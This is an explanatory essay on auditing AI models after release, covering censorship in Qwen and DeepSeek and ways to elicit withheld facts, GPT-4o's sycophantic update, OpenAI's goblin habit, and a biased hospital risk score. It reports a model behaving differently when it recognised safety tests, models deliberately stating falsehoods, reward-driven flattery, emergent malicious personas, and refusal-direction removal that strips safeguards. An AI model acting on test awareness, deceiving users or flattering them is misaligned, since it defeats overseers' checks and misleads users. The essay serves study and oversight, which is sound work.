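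The same outlook lay behind his team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Nanda (2025) recounts in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and at first judged them by how well they reconstructed activations, which taught it little about their usefulness. When the team then tried them on practical tasks, they were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simple probes and steering did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team now looks for a task on which it can check whether an idea helps, and aims to do so within about two weeks of starting to explore it.

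One of Nanda's favourite examples is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed perfectly behaved in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. Researchers compared its activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations while the tests ran. The model then seemed to stop treating them as tests, so the researchers could use them again to look for misbehaviour. They only needed to find a direction in the activations that changed whether the model recognised a test, without understanding how it did so.

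## Qwen and DeepSeek, downloadable models trained to withhold facts

Chinese developers train their language models to handle some subjects in ways the government accepts. Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's models respond to many questions about Chinese politics and history by refusing, changing the subject, or answering falsely. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this to Chinese law, including a 2017 cybersecurity law and rules from 2020 that require companies to filter content. Some of the filtering happens on the developers' servers, but DeepSeek's R1 also censors its replies when people run it on their own machines, so part of the behaviour is in the weights.

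Training models to withhold facts makes a good test for retroactive study, though the developers presumably don't regard the behaviour as a fault. Unlike the faults researchers have planted, it wasn't designed as an exercise for investigators. The models are open-weight and widely used. The withheld facts are well documented outside China, so investigators can check what they recover. The models occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have at least some of the information.

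### Ninety questions and 1,500 facts

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) had one AI model write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Tibet, Falun Gong and the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, and had another, Qwen3-32B, answer each question five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. Because a refusal scored 50 out of 100 and a false answer scored close to 0, the test consists mainly of questions that Qwen answers falsely. Methods that only prevent refusals could therefore improve the scores less.

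To build the reference answers, the researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship, each question 20 times. They split its replies into single facts, checked them with a Google model, and kept those that appeared at least three times, for a total of more than 1,500. The test therefore relies on the output of two American models as its standard of truth, which seems good enough for events this well documented.

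The researchers then tried their methods on Qwen3-32B and on the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which also accepts images. Each model answered every question ten times under each method, and the Google model judged whether each reply stated, omitted or contradicted each fact. When the researchers pooled the ten replies, they counted a fact as recovered if more replies stated it than contradicted it, however many omitted it. Pooling suits an investigator, who can ask the same question many times, but a user normally reads one reply.

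### Which methods recovered the facts

The table gives the pooled results as percentages of all the reference facts. The remaining facts never came up, or came up without a majority either way.

| Method | What it changes | Qwen3-32B: recovered | contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: recovered | contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| Instruction to be truthful | Input | 76.1 | 19.6 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
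| Truthful answers to other questions, shown first | Input | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
| Supplying the start of the reply | Input | 77.4 | 14.7 | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| Having the model write the user's message | Input | 53.6 | 21.0 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format | Input | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
| Steering towards truthfulness | Activations | 84.9 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 37.0 |
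| Removing the direction linked to refusal | Weights | 85.7 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
| Further training on honesty in general | Weights | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | – | 97.8 | 0.8 | 97.8 | 0.8 |

Honesty training produced the largest gain, raising the share of facts recovered from the smaller model from about 26% to 73%. The training examples showed an assistant answering honestly despite an instruction to deceive, or admitting to an earlier deception. None covered the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model itself. But on the larger model, honesty training added less than nine percentage points, and several other methods did better.

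White-box methods, which need access to a model's internals, had no general advantage. Having the model continue plain text needs no such access, and it worked well on both models. Steering, a white-box method, did about as well on the larger model but much worse on the smaller one. Having the model write the user's message recovered fewer facts than using no technique, although it had worked well on the planted faults in AuditBench.

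Some of the methods seem to work mainly by disrupting the censorship, not by making the model more honest. Showing the model unrelated conversations first, or training it further on an ordinary set of chat examples, also made its answers more truthful. But training it on the same questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model made it less honest.

The results for single replies are less encouraging. After honesty training, the smaller model's average reply stated 52% of the facts, up from 14%, but 37% of its replies still contradicted at least one, compared with 45% before. The best result on the larger model was 17% of replies, from continuing plain text. No method removed all the falsehoods. (GPT-4.1-mini contradicted a reference fact in 4% of replies, although the facts came from its own answers, so zero may not be attainable on this measure.)

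It is also unclear how much the smaller model was withholding and how much it had never learned. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, offers a way to tell these apart by showing a model a question with four possible answers and reading from its activations which one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, the method identified answers the models had learned with 70 to 87% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. Recognition stayed high when a model was hiding the answer, but fell to the level seen with unfamiliar questions when researchers had removed the knowledge.

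### Asking a model to judge its own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether anyone could detect the false answers without knowing the facts. They labelled each of the models' ordinary replies truthful or untruthful, left out the ambiguous ones, which made the task easier, and compared detectors by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of untruthful replies flagged + share of truthful replies passed) / 2

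A detector that flags replies at random scores 50%.

The simplest detector was the censored model itself. The researchers showed the model one of its own replies, presented as another model's, and asked whether the reply was accurate. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its untruthful replies and judged 91.7% of its truthful ones accurate, for an average score of 86.3%. GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't have the same censorship, scored 91.8% on the same replies. The gap was wider for the smaller Qwen model, which scored 83.2% against GPT-4.1-mini's 96.3%.

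How the question was asked greatly affected the score. When the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether its last reply contained anything inaccurate, it scored 34%, worse than guessing, because it reported inaccuracies more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones. The censorship training probably taught these models how to answer as an assistant, but not to misjudge text that someone else seems to have written.

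The researchers also trained probes on 306 pairs of examples that had nothing to do with China. The assistant's words were identical within each pair, but the instruction before them asked for accurate information in one example and inaccurate information in the other. The probe for the smaller model scored 82.7%, about the same as asking the model for a judgement. The probe for Qwen3-32B scored 71.3% and flagged 43% of truthful replies. Probes do need less compute, since the model doesn't have to write out a judgement.

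### What the models' internals added

Sparse autoencoders did not help. Casademunt and colleagues trained one on general text and hid words related to China from the system that labelled its features, so that the method could not work as a keyword search. A few features seemed to offer something extra, but most only reflected the words in the text the model was processing. The researchers do not rule out the method working on future models.

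Other white-box methods have done better at a different task, detecting that a model treats a subject specially. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to compare different models' activations, and found a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5 from before and after its training as an assistant. The researchers trained the earlier version to reproduce the later one's activations on harmless text, then looked for subjects on which the two still differed. Of all the groups of subjects compared, the versions differed most on sensitive subjects in Chinese politics. For Meta's Llama 2, the difference on these subjects was smaller than the average difference on harmless ones. But someone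 had to include these subjects in the comparison, and an investigator looking for an unknown fault might not think of the right one.

The mechanism appears to be fairly compact. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) traces how Qwen3-8B goes from recognizing a sensitive subject to refusing. A component in the middle layers acts as a trigger, and attention heads in later layers strengthen the signal. The trigger contributes less than 1% of the measured direct effect on the output, so anyone who looked only at direct effects would miss it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that removing a direction for political sensitivity from four models disrupted the censorship in all of them and led to accurate answers in three. The directions did not carry over from one developer's model to another's, so each family of models probably needs its own search.

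These repairs worked better than those in the triage study, probably because researchers can switch off the censorship, just as they can switch off the heads in CLIP that carry information about written words.

### DeepSeek-R1 and other large models

Casademunt and colleagues repeated the test on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. They used only the two best black-box methods, because the models were too large for them to steer or retrain.

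| Model | Facts recovered, no method | With truthful examples | With plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 92.0% | 86.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 87.4% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 67.2% | 80.5% |

With plain text, the share of DeepSeek-R1's replies that contradicted a fact fell from 37.6% to 5.6%. With truthful examples, the share for Qwen3.5 fell less, from 43.8% to 31.0%.

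Newer models still show the behaviour. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested how often models comply with requests to write about political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests but only 18% of requests about claims critical of China. Such tests can also pick up filters added by the model's host.

### Copies of copies

Models derived from a censored model can inherit its censorship, but a model's lineage is a poor predictor of how much it censors. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and tested them on DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored far fewer of them.

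Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, followed the behaviour through several generations of models. They built a program that searches for refused subjects without a prepared list. It supplies the start of a model's reasoning so that the model goes on to name sensitive subjects. It then has the model write several requests about each subject and checks how many it refuses. Each refused subject becomes a starting point for the next round. On a model whose developers had published its training data, the program found about five sixths of the 36 kinds of request the model had learned to refuse.

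The original model was Llama-3.3-70B, an American model that refused none of the political subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese models. DeepSeek trained a copy of it to imitate R1, and this copy refused them. Casademunt and colleagues left this copy out of their study because it stated falsehoods much less often than R1 did, so the imitation training apparently passed on the refusals better than the false answers. Perplexity, an American search company, then retrained DeepSeek's copy to remove the censorship and released the result as R1-1776. The company had found no censorship in it on a fixed set of test questions.

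Rager and colleagues found that R1-1776 answered questions on the political subjects when its weights were stored at 16 bits each. When the weights were compressed to 8 bits, it refused questions on ten groups of subjects that the uncompressed form answered. Developers routinely compress models to save memory. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the uncompressed form but was running the compressed one in its live service. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

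Rager and colleagues did not establish the cause, but the retraining may have changed many weights only slightly, and the rounding may have undone some of the changes. To use invented numbers, if retraining moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.52 and compression rounds to the nearest 0.05, the weight returns to 0.50. Whatever the cause, testing one copy reveals little about another, even one with the same name, unless the two are identical.

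The search program counts only refusals, so it probably understates the problem. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared ten models and found that they tended to deflect questions in Chinese that they would refuse in English.

In August 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Alibaba puts the figure at more than 300,000. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's finding that people added about 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of the year. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed versions, is one of the largest sources of derived models on the site. Nobody has tested more than a tiny fraction of these models for censorship, and the count excludes private copies.

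### Chinese models inside American products

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, reported on how American companies use these models. They treat the subject as a contest with the Chinese government. The report's foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), compares the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. The chairs' warnings about Beijing's intentions are partly political argument, but the information about the companies is more reliable because the companies supplied it.

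IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one that is part of a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. That makes the comparison with Huawei look exaggerated, at least for DoorDash.

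Customers asking about a booking or a late dinner will rarely bring up Tiananmen Square, so the censorship itself probably does little harm in these products. A more general concern is that people may not know which model a product contains. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. Programmers could also unknowingly rely on a model with a hidden fault that affects their work.

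### What a finding can change

Alibaba and DeepSeek cannot withdraw the downloaded copies, and they have little reason to release a corrected version, since the law requires the behaviour. Any repair has to come from the people who hold copies. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two ways outside groups have altered R1. Some trained it further on factual answers to the suppressed questions, while others found the weights most associated with censorship and removed them. Both methods reportedly preserved most of the model's abilities. Anyone who compresses a repaired version would have to test it again.

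A product's maker can also leave the model unchanged and check its replies. Suppose 40 of 100 replies on censored subjects are untruthful. At the rates measured for Qwen3-32B, asking the model to judge its own replies would catch about 32 of the 40 and wrongly flag 5 of the other 60. The maker could then send the flagged questions to a different model. The checks would catch false answers on subjects nobody had thought to list, but each one takes extra computing time.

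Either remedy requires the maker to know that the product contains a Qwen or DeepSeek model. The House chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product and where they came from. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports this as one of 12 recommendations, which also include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. Such a list would help with a fault in any shared model, including American ones, because whoever found the fault would know whom to warn.

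The same freedom lets people who hold a powerful model strip its safeguards, which the chairs say takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The method that recovered 86% of the facts from Qwen3-32B removes a refusal direction calculated from harmful and harmless requests. If someone downloads a model altered this way to read about Chinese history, that model is also more willing to help with a crime.

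## ChatGPT's flattery and its goblins, faults traced through logs and training data

Unlike the developers of downloadable models, OpenAI can replace a faulty version of ChatGPT for everyone, because ChatGPT is a hosted service. The company also has records of how it trained each model and of what ChatGPT writes to its users. OpenAI used such records to trace two faults that users had complained about, a sudden increase in flattery and a growing tendency to mention goblins. Its accounts of the investigations mention no analysis of the models' activations.

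### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, and about 500 million people used the service each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made the model praise almost any idea a user put to it. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the updated model supported delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account a week after the release. The company watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version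 back first and paying users later on 29 April. The flattering model had been in general use for four or five days.

OpenAI first trains such updates by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good replies written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which several weighted reward signals score the model's own replies on things such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them.

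The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. They included better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

To see how this can happen, take a reward made of two signals:

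reward = *w*₁ × main signal + *w*₂ × user ratings

Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest reply gets 0.77 and the flattering one 0.63. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, they get 0.68 and 0.72, so training now favours flattery, although the main signal still prefers honesty. (These numbers are invented.)

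OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had narrowed the cause to a handful of changes, but it did not describe retraining the model with one change removed at a time, so it did not show how much each contributed.

### Why the tests before release missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the model, and their ratings and usage, compared with those of other users, suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests required for a release measured flattery, though OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company gave its measurements more weight than its testers' impressions and released the update.

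The trial with users was very unlikely to catch the fault, because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If people tend to give flattering replies a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more, and a trial that counts ratings will show an improvement.

Researchers already knew that such ratings are biased. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews work from 2023 which found that people often prefer replies that agree with them, and that training on these preferences can make a model less truthful. A user's approval is also poor evidence that a reply was good for that user. In a later study of 2,405 participants, also described in the paper, people who received validating advice about a personal conflict became less willing to accept responsibility or make amends, yet they trusted the validating assistants more.

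OpenAI had also explicitly told itself to avoid flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a section against it. The company could have seen the need to test for flattery by reading that document.

Outsiders had much less information than OpenAI. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden system prompt and compared the versions from before and after the rollback. Such a comparison can reveal changes to the instructions, but not the reward signals that OpenAI blames for the flattery.

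OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements look good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also conceded that tests will not catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. This means the public will continue to discover some faults first.

OpenAI could withdraw a model within a day, but rolling back the faulty version did not repair it. The restored version may have flattered people too, since OpenAI says it had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some users were also attached to GPT-4o. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, many complained that it lacked GPT-4o's personality, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

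### From a rise in goblins to a single reward

The second fault was harmless and took much longer to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began filling their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

Users complained in November 2025 that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. While OpenAI was checking the model for verbal habits, a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check for those words too. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase did not seem alarming, and the habit continued.

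With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. ChatGPT let people choose a personality for it, and one of the choices was "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

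The uneven spread of goblin mentions suggested that the models had not simply picked up a fashion from the internet. The Nerdy system prompt explained some of the unevenness, since it told the model to be playful and acknowledge the world's strangeness, but it did not mention goblins. OpenAI suspected that training had strengthened the habit.

OpenAI then used Codex, its programming assistant, to compare replies that the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the replies with either word in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

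This figure counts datasets, so it does not show how large the advantage was. The comparison also does not show whether the reward favoured the word itself. A reply with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same reply and scoring it again, but it does not describe such a test. The distinction matters little for removing the habit, because the reward made goblins more common either way.

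### How the habit reached GPT-5.5

The reward applied only to Nerdy replies, so it does not explain why goblins appeared in other replies too. OpenAI tracked both during training and found that as goblins became more common with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. In a made-up example, if the share of Nerdy replies mentioning a goblin rose from 1% to 4%, the share of other replies mentioning one might rise from 0.02% to nearly 0.08%.

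Later training can strengthen the habit. Playful replies get a higher reward, and some of them mention goblins, so the model writes more replies like these. The developer then uses some of them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on those examples is more likely to write about goblins, including in ordinary conversation.

Suppose goblins appear in 1 of every 1,000 replies, and the reward raises this to 3. The developer uses these replies as half of the examples for its next model, and the other half contain no goblins. Goblins then appear in 1.5 of every 1,000 examples. If the next model copies that rate, it starts out mentioning goblins more often than the last model did before the reward, even if nobody rewards goblins again.

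OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become a similar habit, but that most mentions of frogs were justified.

OpenAI had already withdrawn the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's replies. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that setting.

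OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The company announced the model in April, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*, so it knew about the fault and its cause before the release. It presumably didn't think the goblins justified the expense of retraining the model. For Codex, it added an instruction to avoid mentioning them. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction, which also covered raccoons and pigeons, appeared in a document OpenAI had published with the program.

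The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the references to creatures. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the filtered data removed the habit from later models, because as of October 2026 Wu and colleagues had found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models.

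### When a habit spreads beyond one personality

OpenAI showed that the goblins had spread from Nerdy replies to others, but not why they had spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to explain such spreading with smaller open-weight models. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to mention goblins in every reply under one system prompt, then tested them under others. They did this for 15 training prompts and four behaviours, including goblin mentions and flattery, which gave 120 trained models.

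They measured how closely a habit stays tied to its prompt by its narrowness:

narrowness = rate with the training prompt − average rate with other prompts

If a model mentions goblins in 90% of replies with the training prompt and 25% with the others, the narrowness is 65 percentage points.

Before any training, the researchers also measured how far the activations each prompt produced were from the model's activations with no system prompt. The greater the distance, the less a habit learned under that prompt tended to spread. The correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for the Qwen model and 0.59 for the Llama model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default personality underneath the others, and that training which changes the default changes them all.

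Researchers put activations from the untrained model back into the trained one to see whether the goblins disappeared. When the habit was narrow, replacing the activations at the system prompt removed much of it. When it was broad, the activations that mattered were at the short marker that introduces every reply, whatever the prompt.

In one result relevant to companies that train a series of models, models had first learned to mention goblins without a system prompt, and their narrowness after training with a second prompt fell from 63.5 to 4.8. The drop is less surprising because those models already mentioned goblins everywhere. A more informative experiment used ordinary web text to train the model to reply to a "playful" prompt as it would with no prompt. Flattery learned later under that prompt spread much further, with narrowness falling from 26.0 to 5.6, but for goblins it fell only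 from 61.9 to 51.3.

These small models learned from blatant examples, so the results don't establish what happened inside GPT-5.4. They do suggest that OpenAI could measure how close a new personality's activations are to the default before training it.

### Comparing a model before and after bad training

OpenAI's researchers have developed methods for tracing faults through a model's internals. The first appeared in June 2025, two months after the flattering update. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied an effect that other researchers had discovered in GPT-4o. Training on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as code with security holes, made the model malicious on unrelated subjects. When someone needed money quickly, one copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

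To find out what the bad training had changed, the researchers ran the same 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after it and compared the activations using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. Because a large increase might only be a side effect, they then steered the model with each of these features and kept the ten that had the strongest effect on malicious replies.

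The most important of the ten, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the badly trained copies behave better. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that training on the bad examples strengthened this imitation because it made them easier to reproduce. That would also have made the model more likely to say other things such characters might say.

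The feature also gave an early warning, because it was clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad. Tests of behaviour found no malicious replies at that level and detected a problem only when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code.

The fault could be repaired without knowing about the feature. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced malicious replies to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, even though the original fault came from code.

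OpenAI could in principle have made the same comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o in April, since it had both. But Wang and colleagues point out that their own task was much easier. They knew what fault they were looking for, could produce it at will, and had changed the model only by briefly training it on one kind of example. The April update combined many changes, which would probably have shifted many features in ways unrelated to any fault. A search without the test prompts still ranked the toxic persona among the 100 features that had risen most, but someone would have had to read the list and recognise the problem.

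### Tracing a fault within one model

A second method does not need the earlier version of the model. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) compares good and bad replies that a single model wrote to the same prompt, to find which features made the bad one more likely.

The direct way to find out is to set one feature to its average level, see how much less likely the reply becomes, and repeat this for all two million features. To avoid so many runs, they estimated the effect with calculus:

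attribution = −(slope of the loss) × (activation − average activation)

The loss is low when the model gives the reply a high probability. The attribution estimates how much a feature lowers the loss by multiplying the feature's distance above its average by the drop in loss per unit, both measured along the feature's direction. Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average. For the bad reply, the loss falls by 0.2 per unit, so the attribution is 0.6. For the good reply, the loss rises by 0.1 per unit, so the attribution is −0.3. The difference of 0.9 suggests that the feature favours the bad reply. The estimate is reliable only if the slope stays roughly constant between the feature's average and its observed level, so the researchers checked the leading features by steering.

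One of their two test cases, a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, was close to the April fault. They collected 148 pairs of good and bad replies from it. The other test case was a model made malicious by training on wrong health advice. In both cases, the new method found more features that could change the behaviour than a comparison of activations before and after training did.

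The top feature was the same in both cases. It was most active on angry political argument, and the researchers called it "provocative", so an investigator who searched the labels for "flattery" or "agreement" would have missed it. Turning it up increased unwanted endorsement by 40% and malicious replies by 53%. Internal analysis could therefore have shown the April investigators a link between agreeing too readily and being inflammatory, which they would not have guessed from the replies.

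Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not name the model or mention the April update. Their method cannot detect a fault that nobody has noticed, because it starts from replies that someone has already sorted into good and bad.

### Reading the training data before using it

Both faults came from what OpenAI rewarded or used as examples, so the best time to catch them would have been before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, published in June 2026, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire described a way to catch such faults at that stage using features. They worked with preference data, pairs of replies to the same prompt with one marked as better. Training on these pairs makes a model's replies more like the preferred ones, including in ways nobody intended.

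The researchers ran a sparse autoencoder over both replies in each pair and looked for groups of features that were more active in the preferred one. Preferred replies are often longer and activate more features of every kind, so the researchers compared each group of similar examples with the rest of the data to isolate the preferences particular to that group.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a widely used public dataset, to check the predictions. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%. The prompts came from Dolci, so the method might predict replies to new kinds of question less well.

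The search found several kinds of examples that the dataset's users probably would not have wanted. Some taught the model to comply with unsafe requests. Others taught it to flatter people who asked about speculative physics, and the model did so more often after training.

Bhalla and colleagues also planted a goblin habit of their own. They rewrote 5% of the training data so that replies brought up goblins, which was enough for goblins to appear in half of the model's replies on one set of tasks. One way to prevent this was to change the reward:

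new reward = old reward − λ × goblin score

The goblin score measures how strongly the model's activations indicate the habit, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If a reply with goblins has a reward of 8 and a goblin score of 3, a λ of 1 reduces its reward to 5, below that of an equally useful reply with a reward of 7. This penalty and three other methods greatly reduced the habit.

Flattery was much harder to remove. On the physics questions, the best method reduced it slightly, but the change could have been due to chance. The model already flattered people on standard tests before it saw the preference data, and a heavier penalty mainly damaged its other abilities. The researchers think flattery is too closely tied to other qualities, such as politeness, for a penalty to remove it without removing them too.

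OpenAI could search for the word "goblin", so a feature would have added little once someone knew to look. No single word marks flattery, so a method for reading data by concept would be more useful there, but only for noticing the problem in advance. Goodfire published its method after both investigations had ended. OpenAI had published two methods of its own before it traced the goblins to their source in 2026, but in its account it credits comparing replies, checking the rewards and searching the data.

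### Whether release is too late to intervene

Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, claims that detection before deployment is currently the only feasible point of intervention. The rollback of GPT-4o is a clear counterexample, since OpenAI detected the flattery after release and removed it for every user within days. Wu and colleagues record that the Chinese company Xiaomi also acted quickly in September 2026, replacing MiMo-V2.6-Pro three days after its release with a version of the same name that was meant to repeat itself less.

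GPT-5.5 is a different kind of problem for the claim, because OpenAI found the goblins and their cause before releasing the model, yet still shipped the habit in the weights. Since the fault came from training data, OpenAI needed to find it before training started. What it learned from GPT-5.4's users came too late for GPT-5.5 but in time for later models.

Only the company that controls the next round of training can make this kind of repair. Other developers also train their models on replies from systems like ChatGPT, and DeepSeek's version of Llama, which learned to refuse political questions by imitating R1, suggests that models can pick up habits this way. If some of those developers' examples came from a model that flattered users or often mentioned goblins, OpenAI's corrections to its own data will not fix theirs.

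## Risk scores in hospitals and welfare offices, audited after years of use

OpenAI traced its two faults to what it had rewarded in training. In 2019, researchers had already reported the same kind of fault in a much simpler system, a score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Outsiders have also audited a Dutch city's welfare-fraud model and several commercial face-analysis services. Enough time has passed for these audits to have had consequences, and none required working out how a model computed its answers.

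### A hospital score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems offer patients with complex needs extra nursing and more appointments. Because this is expensive, they use software to pick the patients who need it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely sold score. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

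The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the score, and they had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. They studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, using records from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider those in the top 45%.

If the score measured need equally well for both groups, this would hold at every score *R*:

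average illness of Black patients with score *R* = average illness of white patients with score *R*

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed the difference. These measurements were a useful check because diagnosis counts can mislead, since people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses.

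The researchers estimated the effect on selection by simulating swaps at the threshold. They replaced a white patient just above it with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the next two candidates were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The score's inputs were the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical cost in the following year. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, averaging $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients at the median score. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including difficulty getting to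 appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

Suppose a programme has one place and two candidates (the numbers are invented):

| Patient | Chronic illnesses | Spending per illness | Cost next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| B | 5 | $1,500 | $7,500 |

A model that predicts both costs exactly will give the place to A, although B is sicker, so improving its accuracy can't help. If the model predicts the number of illnesses instead, the place goes to B.

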